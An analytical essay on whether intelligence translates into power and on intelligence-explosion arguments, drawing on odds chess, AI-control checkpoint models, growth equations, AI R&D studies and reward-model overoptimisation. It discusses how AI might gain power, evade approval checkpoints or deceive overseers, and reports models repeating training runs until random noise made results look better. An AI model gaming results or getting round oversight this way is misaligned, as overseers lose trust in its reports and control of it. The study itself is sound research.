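Yudkowsky sometimes heard people say that a tiger can eat you no matter how smart you are. He agreed that someone thrown naked into a pit with a tiger would be in trouble, but a falling rock can also kill a person, and nobody concludes that rocks are more powerful than people. He was more interested in what happens when someone interferes. With enough warning, people could deflect an asteroid from the Earth by using a can of black paint to change how sunlight pushes on it. Nothing would then act to restore the asteroid's course or send another in its place.

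A tiger responds to what a person does, following them if they run and waiting under the tree if they climb. But it can respond only to the kinds of things tigers can learn about, so poisoned meat will defeat it.

His third example was Kasparov's match against Deep Blue. The computer examined hundreds of millions of moves a second, and Kasparov lost. If the rules had let him use any means to win, he could have kicked the computer off the table. A kick takes far less optimisation than a win at chess, but Deep Blue could neither foresee nor prevent it. Even one bit of optimisation can be enough to win if the opponent can't undo its effect.

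The side that exerts more bits of optimisation therefore doesn't always win. It also matters whether one side can act somewhere the other has left unguarded, which is one reason Yudkowsky included breadth in his definition of intelligence.

But Kasparov's advantage over Deep Blue came from his body as well as his breadth of skill. Even if Deep Blue had understood everything about kicking, Kasparov could still have kicked it over, because all it could do was choose chess moves. Similarly, the person in the pit may know all about poisoned meat but not have any. An AI that understands power stations better than any engineer can't interfere with one unless it is connected to it in some way, though it might persuade someone to connect it. People who can unplug an AI have the same kind of advantage over it that Kasparov had over Deep Blue.

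### Intelligence and wealth

Robin Hanson replied to *Measuring Optimization Power* that wealth and power also let people achieve goals that would be unlikely by chance, and asked what made intelligence different. Another reader suggested that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, because you can buy a phone that smart engineers designed. That may be true, but it supports Hanson's point, since the buyer doesn't have to be smart.

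Yudkowsky answered that he didn't equate intelligence with raw optimisation power, and the next day he proposed measuring it as that power divided by the resources used. He accepted that when two equally intelligent minds compete, the one with more resources usually wins. A better general can win with fewer troops, and an army with better technology can win with only a handful, but even a suitcase nuclear bomb needs a few kilograms of matter.

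This answer separates two meanings of "intelligence". If the word means raw optimisation power, intelligent systems are powerful by definition, but we can't call an AI highly intelligent until we know what it could achieve with the money, machines and allies it has. If the word means efficiency, a test can show that an AI is intelligent, but it doesn't follow that the AI is powerful, because a brilliant system with almost no resources may achieve less than a mediocre one with far more.

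The argument fails if "intelligent" has the second meaning in the claim that companies are building intelligent systems and the first meaning in the claim that intelligent systems win. Connecting the two requires an empirical claim that a large enough advantage in skill makes up for having fewer resources. The advantage needed will depend on the kind of conflict.

### What skill is worth in chess

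Chess players can measure this trade directly by playing at odds, where the stronger side starts without some of its pieces. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman helps run a set of programs, based on the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, that specialise in such games. The table gives results from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). A draw counts as half a point.

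| Leela starts without | Human's thinking time | Opponents | Leela's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 (average rating 2714) | 75% of 59 games |
| A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Players with an average rating of 2166 | 71% of 31 games |
| Its queen (the human gives up a knight) | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | International master Felix Xie | 56% of 57 games |
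| Its queen (the human gives up a knight) | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 41% of 34 games |

Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player to beat Leela over 30 consecutive games at queen-for-knight odds. Xiong, whose international blitz rating is above 2700, won the prize, and nobody else finished ahead of Leela at that time limit.

The engines have improved quickly. Around 2015, the best engine, playing without one of its knights, was roughly even with typical grandmasters in fast games. In March 2024 Leela played an odds match against the grandmaster David Navara, and it later gave up a knight in a match against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, with an hour each plus 30 seconds a move. An international master who had seen an earlier version's results gave Leela very slim chances of winning a single game against Benjamin, but it won one within three days.

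Kaufman estimates that in slow games, Leela is evenly matched with a player rated about 2600 when it gives up a knight, and with one rated about 2400 when it gives up a rook. He values these handicaps at about three and four pawns, so an extra pawn of handicap lowers the rating of an evenly matched opponent by about 200 points.

Having more time to think helps the human even more than the extra pawn does. At rook odds, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in fast games but only 2321 in slow ones, in which it still moved at blitz speed. The difference of about 600 points is three times the effect of the pawn.

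Leela usually won the slow games by making positions so complicated that its opponents eventually overlooked something. The five human winners simplified the game into an endgame where their extra material was decisive. All five scored at least 97 per cent on a computer's measure of accuracy, while some players who scored 90 to 92 per cent lost. A side with more resources and less skill therefore benefits from limiting its opponent's options.

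Being good at ordinary chess isn't enough to win at odds. Stockfish 16 is far stronger than any human, but one amateur beat it at rook odds on the first attempt, and noted that it isn't designed for such games. Leela's odds programs use networks and search settings chosen for odds games. An AI with fewer resources than its opponents may likewise need to know how they make mistakes, as well as what the best move would be against a perfect opponent.

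Online players have also tried handicaps as large as a queen and two rooks, though *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests those statistics are biased in Leela's favour. At some point skill stops helping altogether, because a player with only a king can't checkmate anyone.

### Individuals and societies

Evidence from outside games is less favourable to the argument. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an ordinary person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from knowledge that people have shared and accumulated over thousands of years, and from institutions that let them work together. An AI as intelligent as one human might therefore achieve very little without access to that knowledge and those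 institutions.

Even within one society, Grace finds that intelligence gives only a modest advantage. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the century's most brilliant mathematicians. She also points out that elephants do not rule gnats, despite being more intelligent.

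A defender of the argument can reply that people are too similar to one another for these comparisons to be much evidence about a far more capable machine. Grace doubts this, because people's abilities can differ greatly. The best and worst chess players, for example, are about 2,000 rating points apart. But in chess, a large gap in skill does overcome a large handicap, so her example shows that the value of skill varies between activities. Income is also a poor test, since many intelligent people don't try to get rich, and an employer or customer is usually not an opponent.

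Grace's strongest point is that someone twice as capable as the best scientist doesn't get technology twice as good as everyone else's, because each scientist contributes only a tiny part of the total. To outdo a society, an AI would need to do as much useful thinking as a society. Grace accepts that many AI systems together might manage this, and she guesses that they would be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. Whether they could take power would then depend on how many there were, how much of their work served their own goals, and what people let them do.

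### Keeping power separate

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in April 2025 that the debate should be about power instead of intelligence. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, defines power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools allow them to change the planet's climate.

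Narayanan and Kapoor describe the feared catastrophe in two steps. Growing capability gives AI systems more power, and that power leads to a loss of human control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to make powerful systems share human aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on the first step instead, by methods such as monitoring systems and limiting what they can access.

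They also think games give a misleading impression of how far AI can surpass people. Chess rewards fast calculation, which most important tasks don't. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Some forecasting error is unavoidable, and they think the best human forecasters already make little more than that.

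The odds games partly support them, since extra time helped the humans enormously. But Leela also won most of its points from players who had 90 minutes each while it moved at blitz speed, so extra time doesn't always make up for the difference in skill.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to the complaint that intelligence is too poorly defined to compare across species. It argues that size is also hard to define, since a long, thin snake may be larger or smaller than a person depending on what we measure, but a jumbo jet is obviously larger than a person. In the same way, nobody can say whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but he was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew. This is a good answer to the complaint about definitions, but it doesn't show how much power an advantage in intelligence brings.

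The reply's evidence on how quickly people adopt AI is more relevant to power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to be slow to use AI where mistakes are costly. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without any formal decision by a hospital. If people hand over decisions this readily, an AI may not need a conflict to gain power.

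Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject that September in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They argued that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They added that many readers find their thesis almost tautological, because its main claim is that AI has its effects when people deploy it. They are right to distinguish power from intelligence, much as Yudkowsky's remark about wealth does. But this distinction doesn't guarantee that people will keep the limits in place. The essay *AI as Normal Technology* also says that the fair comparison is between AI and people who have AI to help them. That is reassuring only if the AI helping them is on their side. The essay concedes that in chess, a person working with an engine can hardly do better than defer to it.

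### A model in which every test takes time

One limit outside the system is the time it takes to run experiments. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models an agent that makes discoveries by choosing hypotheses and testing them one at a time. A share r of the available hypotheses are productive, which means that testing them leads to progress. With probability β, the agent picks the best of these, and otherwise it picks at random from the whole pool. Its chance of picking a productive hypothesis is therefore

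π(β) = β + (1 − β)r

Intelligence is the number β, which runs from 0 to 1. It affects only the choice of hypothesis, and every test takes the same time whoever runs it. The more intelligent agent's speed-up is

M = π(β_high) / π(β_low)

The table compares an ordinary researcher, with β = 0.1, and a superintelligent one, with β = 0.9.

| Productive share of hypotheses | Tests per success, ordinary | Tests per success, superintelligent | Speed-up |
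|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 1 in 20 | 6.9 | 1.1 | 6.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.9 | 1.1 | 8.9 |

The speed-up can't exceed β_high/β_low, which is 9 here, however rare productive hypotheses become. Luuk also ran simulations in which some hypotheses became available only after the agent had confirmed others. The superintelligent agent finished between 1.8 and 8.9 times as fast as the ordinary one. Even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each took one.

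Luuk concludes that believers in a sudden takeover face a dilemma. Intelligence gives a large speed-up only when most hypotheses are wrong, but if the tests are slow, even the fastest agent takes a long time.

The limit of 9 depends on how capable we assume people already are. With β = 0.1, the ordinary researcher in the model finds a productive hypothesis about once in ten tests, even if only one in a trillion is productive, which is a target of about 40 bits. If people could pick out the best hypothesis only one time in a million, the limit would be 900,000.

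The fixed time per test is an even more important assumption, and Luuk calls it the model's strongest commitment. A superintelligent agent might invent a faster test, or one that checks many hypotheses at once. Luuk replies that the agent would have to test the new method too. That is true, but it would have to do so only once. Suppose a project needs nine tests that take 100 units of time each. If the agent first spends 100 units validating a method that cuts each test to 10, it finishes in 190 units instead of 900. The model also leaves out that one result can teach an agent about other hypotheses, and that an agent can discover general rules that eliminate many hypotheses together.

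The model is still useful for showing that better choices alone can't make a slow experiment fast. Luuk accepts that this limit offers much less protection in purely digital settings, where tests are quick. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI's model broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts, though its safeguards were off, no security team was watching and a setup error gave it a head start.

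Luuk recommends compulsory delays and independent approval before important actions in such settings. Adding ten of these checkpoints to a digital simulation cut the superintelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold, because both had to wait for approval. But the simulated agents could not bypass a checkpoint, whereas a real AI might find a flaw in the approval system or deceive the people who run it. Luuk replies that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee a way past the checkpoints, since the AI would also need the access to exploit a flaw and enough time before anyone responded.

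## The argument for rapid self-improvement

In Luuk's model, an agent's intelligence stays the same however many discoveries it makes. Yudkowsky expected a capable enough AI to use its discoveries to make itself more intelligent, and to use the extra intelligence to make more discoveries. The statistician I. J. Good had described this loop in 1965. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a still better machine, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

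### Plotting the right graph

*Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* separates optimisers from the things they make. Natural selection consists of little more than mutation, recombination and reproduction, but it produced cats, which are vastly more complicated. A cat's genes almost never change how natural selection works. The rare products that did change it, such as DNA, cells and sex, were so important that biologists organise the history of life around them.

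Human invention has followed the same pattern. Each discovery makes others easier, so technology has advanced faster and faster. But the people making these discoveries have the same basic brain parts as the first farmers. Writing and science improved how people think, though Yudkowsky considered their effect on the brain itself shallow.

He therefore objected to forecasts that extend a graph of progress over time, because they rely on the optimiser hardly changing. He wanted to plot the optimisation put in against the product that comes out. When an AI redesigns itself, the product is a better optimiser, so the output of one stage becomes the input of the next. Progress over time could then look completely different from anything in the past, even if the relation between input and output stayed the same. A weak AI would fail to improve itself, just as a chimpanzee would fail to rewrite its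 own brain.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that this was reasoning by analogy, good at best for qualitative predictions.

### A simple growth equation

The simplest mathematical version of the loop is

dI/dt = c·Iᵃ

where I is the AI's intelligence in some unit, t is time, c sets the starting speed, and a determines how strongly the speed depends on intelligence. If I starts at 1, the solutions are:

- for a below 1, I = (1 + (1 − a)ct)^(1/(1 − a)), and each doubling takes longer than the last
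- for a equal to 1, I = e^(ct), and every doubling takes the same time
- for a above 1, I = (1 − (a − 1)ct)^(−1/(a − 1)), and the doublings come faster and faster until I becomes infinite at t = 1/((a − 1)c)

The table starts all three cases at a growth rate of 10 per cent a year.

| a | I after one year | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years |
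| 1 | 1.11 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 2 | 1.11 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years |

With a = 2, intelligence becomes infinite after ten years. Nothing physical can do that, so the equation must fail before then, but we can't use it to predict when. The three cases are almost identical after one year, so a short record of growth is little help in estimating a.

All three cases have feedback, but only the last is an explosion. The argument therefore depends on the value of *a*, which Yudkowsky's definition doesn't give, because bits measure how rare an AI's results are rather than how good the AI is at improving AI.

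The choice of unit can change *a* as well. Suppose an AI gains ten bits of optimisation power every year. Its growth is linear (*a* = 0) when measured in bits, but exponential (*a* = 1) when measured by how rare its results are, because every ten bits make them 1,024 times rarer. Growth that becomes infinite in a finite time does so in either unit.

### Returns on reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) discussed the missing quantity as "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He introduced it with the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reactor's growth depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. At k = 1.0006, the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because a few neutrons emerged after a delay. If they had all emerged at once, the level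 would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k.

For AI, k is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky described three scenarios:

- If k is below 1, the process fizzles out. Suppose the gain from w units of work is log₁₀ w. An AI that does 1,000 units of work gains 3. If it reinvests those 3 units, its gain rises only to 3.001.
- If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the world economy, and people have some chance to react.
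- If k is well above 1 and the delays are short, the AI improves explosively. It might rewrite its software or take over more computers, neither of which requires waiting for a new chip factory.

If k is constant and every round of improvement takes the same time, growth is exponential and a is 1. For a to be above 1, k has to rise or the rounds have to get shorter as the AI improves.

Yudkowsky's main evidence against a fizzle was human evolution. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It counts against the idea that every gain in intelligence is exponentially harder than the last. But to estimate *a* from it, we would need a unit for comparing the intelligence of the three, and a reason to think that engineers face the same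 difficulties as natural selection.

Bostrom divided the problem differently in his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group's guide to the book, gives his formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Bostrom's "optimisation power" is the effort that goes into improving the system, not a number of bits. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system more intelligent.

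In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) analyzed two cases where effort is αI + β, with αI coming from the AI and β from outside researchers. If recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, it eventually offsets the AI's growing effort, and growth becomes linear (a = 0). For a to exceed 1, recalcitrance has to fall as the AI improves, or effort has to rise faster than intelligence.

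Bostrom thought recalcitrance, or the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, might be low for an AI that had just reached human level, since it could quickly read the internet or move to more hardware. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* replied that the AI's developers would probably have given it internet text and more hardware long before then. The commenter has turned out to be right about text, because companies train even weak language models on enormous amounts of it.

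### Hanson's thousands of small insights

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts from 2008 in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about growth. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that secretly uses its tools to improve its tools, until it is productive enough to take over most industries. He asked why anyone should find such a takeover more plausible for a small team with an AI.

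The closest real case to rapid self-improvement that Hanson knew of was the work of Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart planned to use each set of tools to build a better one. But the tools don't seem to have made his team radically productive, and he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. On this view, a single project can't get far by using its own output to improve itself, because most of what it needs comes from elsewhere.

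Yudkowsky attributed Engelbart's failure largely to weak feedback. He thought the important factor was how quickly a competitor's output becomes part of its input, and a mouse does very little to improve its user's mind.

Hanson also tested Yudkowsky's account against history. If changes to the optimiser matter most, the arrival of human culture should have increased growth far more than farming or industry did, but the three increases look similar in size. Yudkowsky replied that population and production are poor measures of optimisation. For example, a new kind of wolf might hunt 20 per cent better but use 10 per cent more energy, and if prey is limited, the wolf population will fall.

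The point about wolves is fair, but it leaves his theory with little historical support. Hanson said he hoped Yudkowsky had other data. Yudkowsky answered that he needed only rough predictions, such as whether the curves fall in the "narrow range" that would allow a smooth takeoff. The growth equation doesn't support calling that range narrow, since any a of 1 or less avoids an explosion.

Later events have given mixed support to both views. The leading AI systems come from large companies that depend on the wider economy for chips, data and published research, much as Hanson expected. But he also wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that software might rival human abilities "in centuries", and progress has been far faster than that.

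### Surroundings and experiments

Chollet has objected that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A person's abilities come from a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain, so the other three would soon limit what a better brain alone could do.

Benthall gives a more formal version for prediction. A system can predict better by calculating more accurately or faster, starting with better assumptions, or getting better data. Accuracy can't exceed perfection, and the hardware limits speed. A system can't improve its starting assumptions intelligently without learning from data, and it has to get new data from the world. Benthall concludes that a system can't improve very far by rewriting its algorithms alone.

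We can know that limits exist without knowing how far away they are. An AI might become far better than people at using the data it already has before it reaches any of them. Benthall's limits, like the limit in Luuk's model, matter less in digital work, where an AI can check many of its ideas quickly.

AI research also needs experiments, which take a lot of computing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and experimental computing matter equally, so algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of their product. With a fixed amount of computing, tripling the rate of progress takes nine times as much labour. If AI labour grows in proportion to intelligence, this bottleneck lowers a by 0.5.

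An AI might avoid part of the bottleneck by choosing better experiments or running smaller ones. The model also assumes that labour can always substitute for computing to some extent. If every new idea needed a fixed number of large training runs, extra labour would eventually achieve nothing.

### Whether AI can do the research

Feedback requires AI systems that can do AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an October test in which Epoch AI gave each of two models 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and asked for a new training technique. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human invention that the models had never seen.

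GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5's gain at 2 per cent, and Owen and Bye say its method failed to improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation made their results look better.

GPT-6 Astra later got the highest score, but it seems to have known the human method from its training data. Even so, it didn't fully match the original result, so carrying out a good idea was also difficult. The test suggests that AI working alone would have made slow progress at this kind of invention, which is evidence of a small c. To learn about a, Epoch AI would have to repeat the test with several generations of models and see how quickly the results improved.

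*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a July 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases at one moment can't show how returns change with intelligence, but they suggest that judgement about research could remain a bottleneck even after AI can do the engineering.

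### Whether AI is already speeding itself up

AI can accelerate research without replacing researchers. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a pilot it ran in which participants tried to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A better model therefore helped people improve AI faster, as the feedback argument requires. Calculating *a* would also require knowing how much more intelligent Fable 5 is and whether later improvements are harder to find.

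Anthropic reports a much larger figure for its own staff. According to its *When AI builds itself*, its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But more code doesn't mean equally more progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at progress itself. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and it observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

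Cotra calculates that doubling overall progress may require AI to speed up researchers' labour about tenfold. Growth in the computing power used for training hasn't sped up, so progress in algorithms has to more than double. In Cotra's calculation, that progress rises only with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase by much more. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

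If a were above 1, we would expect progress to accelerate, but a one-off improvement could produce the same doubling. The blogger nostalgebraist, in a November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's progress on a public index of capabilities also sped up about twofold in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to explain it. The likely cause then was large-scale training in reasoning, and Anthropic may have got the same benefit a year later. On nostalgebraist's reading, each company's progress was roughly a straight line both before and after it sped up. If a were above 1, continuing feedback should keep making the line steeper, and a year of noisy data can't rule that out.

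### How hard the next improvement is

The remaining evidence is about how quickly algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so developers need about a sixth as much computing as the year before to reach the same capability. To get a value for *a* from this rate, we also need to know how much research effort produced it.

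If research effort, including experimental computing, doubled every year while efficiency grew sixfold, then efficiency doubled about 2.6 times for each doubling of effort, and each doubling of efficiency was about 31 per cent harder than the one before. If AI systems then do all the research, and doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many of them on the same chips, their labour doubles while the difficulty rises by only 31 per cent, so progress accelerates. If experimental computing is fixed, Cotra's square root reduces the increase in effort to 41 per cent, which is only just enough for progress to accelerate.

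The table takes I to be algorithmic efficiency and repeats the calculation for effort that tripled every year.

| Past growth in research effort | a if only labour matters | a if experimental computing is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled every year | 1.61 | 1.11 |
| Tripled every year | 1.39 | 0.89 |

A modest change in the assumptions moves a from one side of 1 to the other. The sixfold estimate could also be too high for this purpose. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some new algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Part of the past improvement in algorithms may have depended on growing computing budgets, so it would not continue without them. Davidson expects this effect to be small because he guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, and he asks them to publish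 the data needed to check this.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan, 2026). This favours the table's column with the higher values of a, because it makes it more plausible that AI could keep improving without ever larger training runs. But Kaplan also called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which favours the column with the lower values.

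## Bits of selection in language models

Language models allow an exact count of the bits, which is impossible in the risk arguments because nobody can list every possible plan or future. The model gives each possible answer to a question a probability, and these probabilities form the baseline distribution. A scoring program ranks the answers, and the outcome is the answer the user keeps.

### The best of n answers

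Best-of-n selection means drawing n answers from a model and keeping the one with the highest score. An answer's optimisation power is −ln u nats, where u is the probability that a fresh draw would score at least as high and one nat is 1.44 bits. If no two answers tie, a single random draw is equally likely to have any u from 0 to 1, so its optimisation power averages one nat.

The nth draw has a 1 in n chance of being the best so far. If it is, it beats the old record by one nat on average, just as a random answer from the top 1 per cent is on average one nat rarer than the 1 per cent cut-off. The nth draw therefore adds 1/n nats, and the expected total is the harmonic number

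Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

For large n this is about ln n + 0.58.

AI researchers usually report the KL divergence of the selected answers from the model's ordinary ones, which reverses the direction used in Garrabrant's measure. Best-of-n selection multiplies an answer's probability by n(1 − u)^(n − 1). *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) averages the logarithm of this factor over the selected answers and gets

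KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n nats

| Draws (n) | Expected optimisation power (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 0 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 10.8 | 8.5 |
| 60,000 | 16.7 | 14.4 |

The KL divergence column shows how much selection changed the probabilities. With 1,000 draws, the very best answers become almost 1,000 times as likely, which is about 10 bits. The rest gain less or become less likely, so the average is 8.5 bits. The optimisation power column shows how rare the result is, including the 1.44 bits that a random answer would average.

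Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the KL formula is only an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as exact. Suppose a model has two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. The KL divergence and the expected optimisation power both stay below one bit however many times the model draws, while the formula gives 2.0 bits for ten draws and keeps growing with more. The formula is nearly right when the model is unlikely to give the same answer twice.

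### When the score is only a proxy

Developers often want answers that people would prefer, but asking people to judge every answer is too expensive. Instead, they train a reward model to predict people's choices and use its score as a proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a system optimises this proxy too hard.

They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy, either by best-of-n selection or by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that answers that earned a high reward become more likely. The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence in nats, these curves fitted the results:

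- best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in the gold score, α sets how quickly it rises at first, and β sets how much the proxy's faults reduce it. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain from best-of-n selection peaks at about 1,400 draws and falls to zero only at about 200 billion, because KL divergence grows so slowly with n. Gao and colleagues chose the first curve using results for up to 1,000 draws, then found that it still fit at up to 60,000.

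Random errors in the proxy would normally slow the rise without reversing it. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, a proxy might learn to score longer answers higher and keep doing so after extra length stops helping. The number of bits of selection, measured by the proxy's ranking, then keeps increasing while the answers get worse by the standard people care about.

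*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the effect of the amount of data, which the 2022 study had not pinned down. If the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, they proved that

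gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. The first term explains the square root in the earlier curves. For the best of 1,000 draws, it allows a gain of at most 3.4 standard deviations, and a perfect score would achieve 3.2. The second term means that extra selection eventually stops helping unless the proxy has more data.

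They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 draws. The best achievable gain was roughly proportional to the square root of ln M. If it were exactly proportional, 500 times as much data would raise the gain by only about 40 per cent. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted about as well as its square root (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the evidence for very slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact curve. The gold standard was also a model rather than people.

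### Why KL divergence can mislead

Gao and colleagues warned against using KL divergence to compare different methods of optimisation. In their experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection to achieve the same improvement. A change unrelated to the reward, such as a new writing style, can raise KL divergence without improving the answers.

A rare answer can also become much more likely while the KL divergence stays small. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) shows that under a fixed limit on KL divergence, an option's probability can rise from a tiny δ to the order of 1/ln(1/δ). With a limit of one nat, the probability of a one-in-a-billion answer could rise to about 6 per cent. Choosing the best of 1,000 draws has a KL divergence of 5.9 nats, but it can't raise the same answer's probability above one in a million, because the answer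 must first appear among the draws.

Best-of-n selection, like Yudkowsky's formula, uses only the ranking of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always the best choice for best-of-n selection, but in reinforcement learning it can do worse than a less accurate one.

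### Many attempts at the same problem

Proxies matter less when a program can check whether an answer is correct. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models many attempts at each problem and measured the share of problems solved at least once. On SWE-bench Lite, a test of fixing bugs in real software, one model solved 15.9 per cent of problems with one attempt and 56 per cent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 per cent with a single attempt.

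The benefit of repeated attempts depends on how rare a correct answer is. If a model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, 250 attempts have a 92 per cent chance of including a correct answer. If it solves the problem one time in 10,000, the chance is only 2.5 per cent. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses this difference in difficulty to explain why average success improves slowly and steadily with more attempts. The chance of failing any one problem falls exponentially, but a test contains many very hard problems that need far more attempts than the rest.

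Repeated sampling works because the model is already a very good baseline. The earlier search for a proof of 200 symbols required 1,000 bits of selection. If a model writes that proof once in 1,000 attempts, the model already supplies about 990 of those bits, and selecting from its answers supplies the other 10.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Reinforcement learning also makes correct answers more common, so it might do nothing that repeated sampling couldn't. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) tested this by comparing base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Each model got up to 1,024 attempts per problem in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning.

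The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 per cent ahead after 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the success rate with one attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent but lowered the success rate within 256 attempts.

Training can raise a model's average success on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve with many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time, so 128 attempts at each will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the success rate to 90 per cent on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, average success with one attempt rises from 5 to 45 per cent, but extra attempts can never solve the second problem.

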